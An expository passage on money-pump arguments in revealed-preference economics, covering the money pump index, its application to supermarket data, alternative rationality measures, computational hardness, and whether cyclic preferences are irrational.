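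This reveals an inconsistency only if the trader gains on both sales. Suppose another shopper buys five kilos of apples at £2 a kilo when she has plenty of money, and one kilo at £1 when she is short of it. A trader who supplied her in the same way would gain £5 on the larger sale and lose £1 on the smaller one, making £4 overall. But she has only bought fewer apples when she was poorer, which is compatible with transitive preferences. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) therefore distinguishes two notions of the money pump, corresponding to two notions of maximising utility. It argues that the amount a trader can extract is a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from maximising utility.

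Echenique and colleagues applied their index to food purchases in the American Midwest from 1991 to 1993. They found many violations, but the amount a trader could extract was mostly small. When they used the index as a statistical test that allows for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational. In an earlier version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), they reported that most households deviated from rationality but came close to it by the index.

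Other measures can rate the same shopper differently. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes some that count violations, find the largest consistent set of purchases, or calculate how much each budget would have to change to remove the inconsistency. Someone with many violations that each cost a penny will do badly on a count of violations but well on the money pump index.

The index can also be hard to calculate. Echenique and colleagues suggested taking its mean or median over a shopper's violations, but Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in a comment on their paper that both are computationally hard for large data sets. A hundred shopping trips contain 4,950 possible pairs and more than a billion billion possible cycles of ten trips.

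These results suggest that ordinary shoppers are in little danger of being exploited. Even the small sums may overstate the danger, because a trader would need to know in advance what each shopper would buy at each price. The violations may also come from changes in needs or tastes rather than from cyclic preferences, since a shopper may have guests one week or develop a taste for pears.

How often people are actually exploited doesn't settle whether cyclic preferences are irrational. People often make mistakes in arithmetic, and most of these do little harm, but they are still mistakes. On Gustafsson's view, a shopper who would knowingly pay a penny for nothing has faulty preferences even if nobody ever asks her for the penny. If he is wrong, one of his premises about rational choice is false, and records of what people buy can't show that.
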